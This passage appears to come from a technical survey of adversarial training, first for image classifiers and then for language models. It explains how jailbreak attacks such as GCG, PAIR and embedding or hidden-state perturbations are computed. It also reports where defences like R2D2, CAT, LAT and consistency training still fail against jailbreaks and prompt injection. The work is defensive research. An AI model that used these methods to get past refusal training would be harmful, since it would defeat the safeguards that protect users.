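Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than ordinary ones, especially against defended victims. They did so in all 32 pairs with a defended victim and 27 of the 32 with an ordinary victim. Most of the exceptions involved closely related architectures. For example, perturbations from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced an ordinary EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.4%, while those from an adversarially trained B0 reduced it to 22.9%.

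The researchers suggest that transfer differs because adversarially trained models rely on features that many models share. When they mapped which pixels influenced each model, a defended DenseNet121 responded to the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the ordinary version responded more to feather textures and patches of background. The maps illustrate this explanation, but a few images can't establish that it is correct.

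Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) reached a different result for ordinary victims in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, many of them from RobustBench, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. For the defended surrogates, they used the models with the lowest, median and highest accuracy under white-box AutoAttack on each dataset.

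On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered undefended victims' average accuracy to 22.6% when the surrogate was also undefended, but only to between 71.8% and 79.3% when the surrogate was defended. Defended victims averaged 85.2% accuracy against attacks from undefended surrogates and 78.7% to 80.6% against attacks from defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that attackers do best when the surrogate and victim are both defended or both undefended.

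*RobustBlack* also found that attack success depends on the match between surrogate and victim. Its first test compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, using attacks computed on ordinary surrogates. The strongest attack, which also queries the victim, succeeded on 89.56% of images against the ordinary network and 3.56% against the defended one, where none of the eleven attacks reached 4%. In wider tests, switching to robust surrogates raised the success rate by 6.42 percentage points on average.

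### Why a little adversarial training can help the attacker

An older finding helps explain the disagreement about ordinary victims. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability From Surrogate Training*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied a pattern known as "little robustness", in which a surrogate's attacks first transfer better and then worse as its training budget increases from zero.

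Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two competing effects. The first is that adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss surface smoother. Its training loss can be written as the clean loss plus an extra term for the damage the worst perturbation does:

$$L(x) + \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x)\Big]$$

If the clean image lies at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero, and for small budgets the bracket is roughly

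$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

where σ is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. Training therefore penalises curvature, and doubling the budget makes the penalty four times as large. As Demontis and colleagues had found, attacks transfer better from surrogates with smoother loss surfaces.

The second effect is that training on perturbed images makes the surrogate less like models trained on clean images, so its gradients align less well with theirs. At small perturbation budgets, smoothness improves quickly while alignment declines slowly. At larger budgets, smoothness has little room left to improve, but alignment keeps declining.

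Mild adversarial training of the surrogate made attacks modestly more successful on average. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 fooled four ordinary networks an average of 81% of the time when they came from an ordinary surrogate and 87% when they came from an adversarially trained one. At 4/255 the averages were 55% and 57%, and success against one of the networks, DenseNet121, fell from 70.7% to 65.3%. Training methods that smooth the loss surface without perturbing the images worked better, which supports the idea that perturbing training images has a drawback for the attacker.

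Across many training methods, smoothness and alignment together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in attack success on CIFAR-10. Smoothness became more important relative to alignment as the attack budget grew. For a ResNet-50 victim, the correlation between alignment and success fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255. A larger perturbation moves the image further from the original, so the attacker gains more from a gradient that stays useful over that distance.

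### Comparing the budgets

The findings differ most for ordinary victim models. Against these, adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than ordinary surrogates in *Defense That Attacks*, but much weaker ones in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues. The table compares the perturbation budgets and the victims' average accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates, then from adversarially trained ones.

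| Study and dataset | Defence budget of surrogates | Attack budget | Ordinary victims (%) | Defended victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 2/255 | 16/255 | 32.9 / 26.6 | 48.1 / 13.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 22.6 / 71.8–79.3 | 85.2 / 78.7–80.6 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 | 42.6 / 67.6–70.4 | 70.0 / 67.3–68.3 |

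Fenaux and colleagues take the defence budget to be the one at which RobustBench ranks the models, and their surrogates had to resist perturbations as large as those in the attack. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* had trained on perturbations an eighth as large. Zhang and colleagues' account implies that these more mildly trained surrogates would stay better aligned with ordinary victims, and that their smoothness would be an advantage at the large attack budget. This would explain both results, but no study has confirmed it by varying the two budgets with the same models and attacks. The two studies also differ in their choice of attack, since Fenaux and colleagues average over nine attacks, some of them weak.

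The studies agree that defended surrogates produce stronger attacks on defended victims, but they differ greatly on how much stronger. The average gap is 35 points in *Defense That Attacks*, 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 for Fenaux and colleagues, and 2 to 3 points on ImageNet. The 35-point gap comes from an attack far stronger than those the victims were trained to resist. The defended DenseNet201, for example, had only 9.7% accuracy under a direct 20-step PGD attack at 5/255. At 4/255, one of the strongest attacks Fenaux and colleagues tried gained 6.4 points from a defended surrogate, close to the average gain in *RobustBlack*.

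Zhang and colleagues found that very mild adversarial training of a surrogate aligned its gradients more closely with those of an adversarially trained VGG16, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.131 to 0.178. The surrogate's gradient similarity to an ordinary VGG16 barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139.

Fenaux and colleagues' claim that a surrogate's robustness does not matter applies only among defended models, so it is compatible with the advantage of defended surrogates over ordinary ones. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box accuracy, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates to attack the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant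 at the 5% level, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect. But it gives no reason to expect that attacks from the most robust surrogate always transfer best.

### Choosing sources for training

A defender who trains against surrogates should include at least one that is adversarially trained. An attacker would naturally use ordinary surrogates against an undefended victim, but has a reason to switch to an adversarially trained one if the victim is defended. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from ordinary surrogates raised defended victims' average error by 4.6 points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. The PubDef results also support including an adversarially trained surrogate, because that defence generalised well to new models only when training had covered their type.

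The same switch would probably weaken the results for deepfake detectors. A 6.2% success rate for attacks from familiar, undefended models is not good evidence that a detector can resist attacks from a defended model not used in its training. A fairer test would hold out a few defended models from training and use them to generate the attacks, preferably at more than one budget.

Training on perturbations from the model itself remains a strong option even when attackers can't see the weights. In *RobustBlack*, adversarially training a ResNet-50 without a surrogate cut the strongest attack's success rate from 89.56% to 3.56%. If attackers used robust surrogates and this rate rose by the average 6.42 points, about nine in ten attacks would still fail.

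Training with more surrogates does not seem to solve the problem of attacks on unfamiliar images. On Celeb-DF-V2, attack success stayed near or above 50% whatever the source of the training perturbations. Serrano and colleagues trained all their detectors on FaceForensics++ alone, so they did not test the obvious remedy of adding perturbed images from other datasets.

Since attackers gain from matching the victim, a defender might also keep quiet about whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the value of this secrecy by treating the choice as a game. For one attack on ImageNet, the victims' average error was:

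| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim (%) | Defended victim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and causes 36.41% error. A defender who says nothing can choose at random, using an undefended model with probability $q$. The best $q$ makes both surrogates equally effective:

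$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an expected error of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error by 0.34 points. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. The choice of training matters far more. In the same example, the error is 58.16% when the attacker knows that the victim is undefended, almost 22 points higher than when the attacker knows that it is defended.

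## 2021–2026: Language models, where generating attacks is the main cost

A single attack on a text can take thousands of passes through a model, compared with about ten for a typical attack in image training. This gives trainers even more reason to reuse old attacks or generate new ones on a model that takes less compute to run.

### Why attacking text requires a search

An attacker can change a pixel value by any small amount, so one gradient gives a useful direction for changing the whole image. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker has to replace one token with another instead of changing it slightly. A gradient can suggest which token to replace, but the attacker still has to try replacements and run the model on each altered text.

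The number of ways to alter a text by substituting words grows exponentially with its length. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions of a text with $N$ words and $M$ possible substitutes for each. A 100-word review with ten synonyms per word has about $10^{104}$ such versions. Practical attacks search only a tiny fraction of them but may still need tens of thousands of forward passes to find one adversarial example.

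Yoo and Qi designed a faster attack for training text classifiers, called A2T. It ranks the words by how strongly the loss depends on them:

$$I(x_i) = \|\nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. One forward-and-backward pass ranks all the words by importance, whereas older attacks run the model once for each word, with that word deleted. A2T then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most important. It rejects replacements that change the part of speech or that alter the meaning too much, as measured by a small language model.

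Attacking 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler, an older attack. At A2T's speed, attacking all 20,000 training reviews once would take about 33 hours.

### Stored and regenerated attacks on text classifiers

The option that takes the least compute is to fine-tune a classifier, attack it once and add the resulting texts to the training data. Yoo and Qi instead trained for one epoch on clean text, then attacked the current model before each of three further epochs. Each time, they aimed to collect enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of the training set, and trained on this fixed set together with the original texts for that epoch.

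Yoo and Qi's tests show how quickly a stored set of adversarial texts becomes less effective, although they did not train a model on such a set for comparison. They took 1,000 adversarial texts that had fooled an ordinary classifier based on the language model BERT and tested them on the version trained with A2T. They also ran each attack from scratch on both models. The table gives attack success rates on IMDB.

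| Attack | New attacks on ordinary BERT (%) | New attacks on A2T-trained BERT (%) | Stored attacks on A2T-trained BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 10.9 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 21.6 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

Only 6% of the stored TextFooler texts still fooled the trained model, but a new TextFooler search succeeded on 66% of reviews. As in the linear example with three features, resistance to old perturbations is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. A trainer who kept using the stored texts would mostly train the model on examples it already classified correctly. The effect was weaker on MR, a smaller set of film reviews, where 42% of the stored TextFooler texts still worked and new searches succeeded 91% of the time.

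Some of the improvement may come simply from having more training text. Yoo and Qi translated reviews into German and back, then added the results to the training data. A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%, although back-translation uses no attack.

A2T training also raised clean accuracy slightly in six of eight comparisons, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on IMDB. In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. A variant of A2T that took replacement words from a language model's predictions instead of a list of synonyms lowered it in all eight comparisons. Yoo and Qi suspect that such replacements often change a text's meaning and so make its original label wrong.

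### A pool of attacks that training keeps refreshing

Attackers of chat models usually want a harmful answer, not a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. One of the best-known methods for finding jailbreaks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens $s$ to a harmful request $x$ and searches for the string that makes a chosen harmful reply $t$ most likely:

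$$\min_{s} \; -\log f_\theta(t \mid x, s)$$

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list promising token replacements, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard test for such attacks, reports that one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card.

*HarmBench* also introduced a training method called R2D2 that keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them as the model changes:

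```
for each of 500 updates:
    pick 8 attacks from the pool
    improve each with 5 GCG steps on the current victim
    train the victim to refuse these prompts
    also train it on ordinary conversations
    every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool
```

The approach borrows from fast adversarial training on images, where methods such as ATTA carry perturbations from one epoch to the next. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Computing eight attacks from scratch for each of the 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

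GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. Although R2D2 training kept recomputing GCG attacks on the model being trained, the improvement was smaller against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

The requests were also too uniform. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the R2D2 model refused the command "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Refreshing the attack strings could not correct this, because the pool varied the strings much more than the style of the requests.

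### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings, which can change by any small amount. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful prompt. Ten gradient steps on the current victim push these vectors towards a harmful reply $\hat y$, within a limit on their length:

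$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; -\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

The trainer then makes a safe reply $y$ more likely and the harmful one less likely, with δ held fixed:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

CAT also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. A variant called CAPO replaces this extra data with a loss that keeps the model close to its original version.

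The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type these attacks. The worst-case argument for image training doesn't apply here, because replacing a token can move its embedding much further than ε. Whether CAT protects against text attacks therefore has to be tested experimentally.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The PAIR attack succeeded against Zephyr 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack in the main tests after CAPO training, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral after CAT. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even a model with no failures could have a true failure rate of about 7%.

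CAPO without the perturbations did not improve robustness, which is good evidence that the perturbations matter. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the published p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of the same one.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain this protection through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *MixAT* (2025) tries to widen the protection by combining embedding perturbations with real text attacks during training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT improves on CAT at a similar running time.

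### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the model. It perturbs the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better than changing the input, because hidden states represent more abstract features. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the perturbed layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the attack looks for

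$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is a harmful reply. In the jailbreak experiments, they perturbed four layers at once and trained the model to refuse anyway.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B after ordinary refusal training and after a version that added perturbations of both embeddings and hidden states.

| Attack | Original model (%) | Refusal training (%) | With perturbations (%) |
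|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The perturbations raised the number of training passes ninefold and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The comparison does not separate the effect of hidden-state perturbations from that of embedding perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the trained model with handwritten prompts, though they found this relatively difficult.

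CAT and CAPO use much less computation than R2D2, but how much less depends on the measure. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 2,570 passes for one R2D2 attack and 20 for one CAT attack. Over a whole training run, they report a 299-fold reduction, which matches their count for CAPO. Their count for CAT implies a reduction of about 700-fold.

Sheshadri and colleagues count over 700 times fewer passes for their method than for R2D2, but it used only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The GPU-hour figure is probably a better guide to what a trainer would save in practice, because pass counts ignore parallel processing. Xhonneux and colleagues also assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, while *HarmBench* reports 500.

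### A pruned copy of the victim as the surrogate

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of the compute in LAT, even though it does not search over tokens. They reduce this by computing the perturbations on a smaller copy of the model being trained, which they use as a surrogate.

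Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. MLP blocks contain about two-thirds of the parameters, so He and colleagues prune only these. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$, they compute the score

$$s_{l,j} = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t} \left| a_{t,j}^{(l)}(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}} \right|$$

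where $a_{t,j}^{(l)}(x)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. The sum runs over a small sample of clean training data. The product of activation and gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were switched off. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.01 contributes 0.02 to its score, while a less active one with activation 0.1 and gradient 0.5 contributes 0.05. He and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers together and remove the lowest-scoring quarter.

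They also reduce the cost of updating the victim. Instead of training all its weights, they freeze them and learn a small correction to the hidden states at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ selects 64 directions in the space of hidden states, and the correction can change $h$ only along these. This is low-rank fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, it trains 0.0066% as many parameters as the full model has. The procedure becomes:

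```
copy = victim without its lowest-scoring MLP neurons

for each batch x, y:
    give the copy the victim's current correction
    d = 8 PGD steps on the copy's hidden states
    loss = L(victim, x, y) + L(victim with d added, x, y)
    update the victim's correction
```

Unlike the fixed surrogates in image training, this surrogate changes with the victim. The original weights stay frozen and the copy receives every new correction, so the two models differ only in the neurons missing from the copy. The method generates new perturbations for every batch, which makes it closer to training with perturbations from the victim than to training on stored attacks.

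### What the approximation theorem says

He and colleagues derive a bound on how much attack strength the pruning loses. At attack step $s$, let $G_s$ be the loss increase from a step in the full victim's direction minus the increase from a step in the copy's direction. Both are measured on the full victim. Over $K$ steps of size η, with high probability,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{K} G_s \le C\,\eta \sum_{s=1}^{K} M_s + o(K\eta), \qquad M_s = \Big(\sum_{j\ \text{pruned}} (a_{s,j}\, r_{s,j})^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

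where $a_{s,j}$ is a pruned neuron's activation and $r_{s,j}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The loss of attack strength is therefore small if the pruned neurons have small products of activation and gradient.

Suppose four neurons have products of 10, 3, 2 and 1. Removing the neuron with the smallest product gives $M_s = 1$. Removing one at random gives an average $M_s^2$ of $(100+9+4+1)/4 = 28.5$, or a root-mean-square $M_s$ of about 5. Random pruning is worse because it sometimes removes the neuron the attack depends on most.

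The theorem explains the scoring rule but doesn't show that a 25% cut is safe. Its proof assumes that the copy's gradient equals the victim's gradient minus the pruned neurons' contribution, but removing neurons also changes the activations and gradients of the others. The proof also requires every pruned neuron to have an activation above some minimum $m_0$, and the constant $C$ grows as $1/m_0$. The scoring rule tends to remove neurons with activations close to zero, which can make the bound very loose.

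### How much the pruning and the low-rank update cost

He and colleagues varied the pruning for Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had turned into an IMDB review classifier. To test the defense, they ran GCG on the full defended model, with ten extra tokens.

| Neurons removed from the copy | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 25%, lowest scores | 33 |
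| 50%, lowest scores | 89 |
| 75%, lowest scores | 95 |
| 25%, at random | 95 |
| 25%, by difference in activation between classes | 97 |

Training on perturbations from a badly pruned copy gave almost no protection against the attack, which succeeded 97% of the time without any defence, even though the copy shared all its remaining weights with the victim and received each new correction. Which neurons were removed mattered more than how many, since removing a random quarter did more harm than removing the lower-scoring half.

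The 7-point loss from removing the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons is less certain, because the test set had only 100 reviews and a gap of this size could be chance. On EnronSpam, a collection of emails, the same pruning lowered attack success from 26% to 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the pruning removed irrelevant neurons that had made the attack's direction noisier. Removing half of the neurons raised attack success on EnronSpam to 76%, which agrees with the IMDB result that heavy pruning ruins the surrogate.

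He and colleagues report that pruning a quarter of the neurons cuts the compute for each training step by 19.6%. The formulas in their appendix imply a reduction of about 15%, partly because the weight updates still use the full victim model.

They also compared the whole method with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, again with IMDB reviews. The last column gives trillions of arithmetic operations per training step.

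| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | GCG success (%) | Operations per step (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 97 | – |
| R2D2 | 100 | 58 | 3,750 |
| LAT | 95 | 2 | 167 |
| CAT | 98 | 8 | 185 |
| Pruned copy and low-rank update | 98 | 15 | 140 |

The new method used 1/27 as much compute as R2D2 and resisted GCG attacks much better, though He and colleagues ran R2D2 for only five rounds and note that more might help. Compared with LAT, the new method used 16% less compute, but GCG attacks succeeded 15% of the time, up from 2%. The appendix formulas give almost exactly 140 trillion operations for an unpruned copy and about 120 trillion for a pruned one, so the published figure may leave out the effect of pruning, and the true saving may be larger.

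The 13-point loss of robustness on Llama combines the effects of pruning and low-rank fine-tuning, which no experiment separates for this model. For Pythia on IMDB, GCG attacks succeeded 14% of the time with LAT, 26% with low-rank fine-tuning and no pruning, and 33% with both. Low-rank fine-tuning therefore came with a 12-point increase in attack success, and pruning with another 7 points. This split is rough, because the LAT baseline also used a different perturbation budget and attacked the last 20 tokens instead of the last 120.

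Results for different ranks also suggest that the small update limits robustness. GCG's success rate on Llama was 15% when the correction could use 64 directions, 56% with 32 and 94% with four. A higher-rank correction might recover more of LAT's robustness, but He and colleagues did not report results for ranks above 64.

Low-rank fine-tuning probably also explains most of the memory saving, because gradients don't have to be stored for the frozen weights. Peak memory for Pythia fell from 25.4 to 11.0 gigabytes. Time per step fell by 32% for Pythia and 13% for Qwen2.5-3B.

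All of these results come from two-class tasks, in which the victim labels a text instead of answering a request. Inputs in the third task, PasswordMatch, have only 12 to 20 tokens, so adding ten changes them substantially. On this task, GCG succeeded 88% of the time after LAT and 52% after the pruned-copy method, but only 4% after R2D2. Perturbing hidden states seems a poor substitute for real text attacks when the attacker can rewrite a large part of the input. He and colleagues expect the savings in compute to carry over to models that generate text, but leave testing robustness to jailbreaks for future work.

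### Fixed training attacks against attackers that adapt

Defences trained on a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them, but their robustness also depends on what the model learns from each attack.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of learning from the same fixed data. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a "wrapped" version that an attacker has altered. For jailbreaks, the wrapped version is a rewrite that had made the undefended model comply. About 100 such pairs, along with 100 harmless instructions, were enough for each model.

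The first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same reply that the original model gave the clean one, including any written reasoning. The second, activation consistency training (ACT), compares hidden states instead:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\| h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t] \big\|^2$$

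Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The sum covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, typically about six, which mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. The trainer can store the clean prompt's hidden states in advance, so each step takes one forward-and-backward pass and doesn't require generating an attack.

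Shah and colleagues first tested five reasoning models on fixed attacks. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to attack each defended model, with a reward for attacks that worked. These adaptive attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models.

Defences can rank differently under fixed and adaptive attacks. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or other data try to redirect the model. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT, while adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. The ranking clearly reversed, but the increase for each method is only approximate because the two tests used different benchmarks.

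ACT also did better than BCT against adaptive prompt injection on three of the other four models. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, where BCT was more robust but lost much of its accuracy on clean tasks. Neither method withstood the attacks on Gemma-4-E4B-it.

After ACT, fixed jailbreak attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five models. Even adaptive attacks had a success rate near zero on three models. BCT protected models much less reliably, except on GPT-OSS-20B, where the two methods were about equal. ACT lowered MMLU scores by a few points more than BCT did.

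Fixed attack data can therefore protect a language model against new attacks, much as training on the robust image dataset of Ilyas and colleagues gave models white-box robustness without new perturbations. ACT may generalise better because it brings the model's internal representation of a disguised request closer to that of the plain request, which the model already refuses. BCT trains the model only to give the right reply, which it can learn to do by recognising the disguise.

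The adaptive attackers wrote ordinary text and did not use the victim's gradients, so their success rates are not worst-case figures. Shah and colleagues also changed only the attacks used in testing. A direct comparison would train one model on stored wrapped prompts and another on prompts regenerated as the model changes, then test both against the same adaptive attacker.
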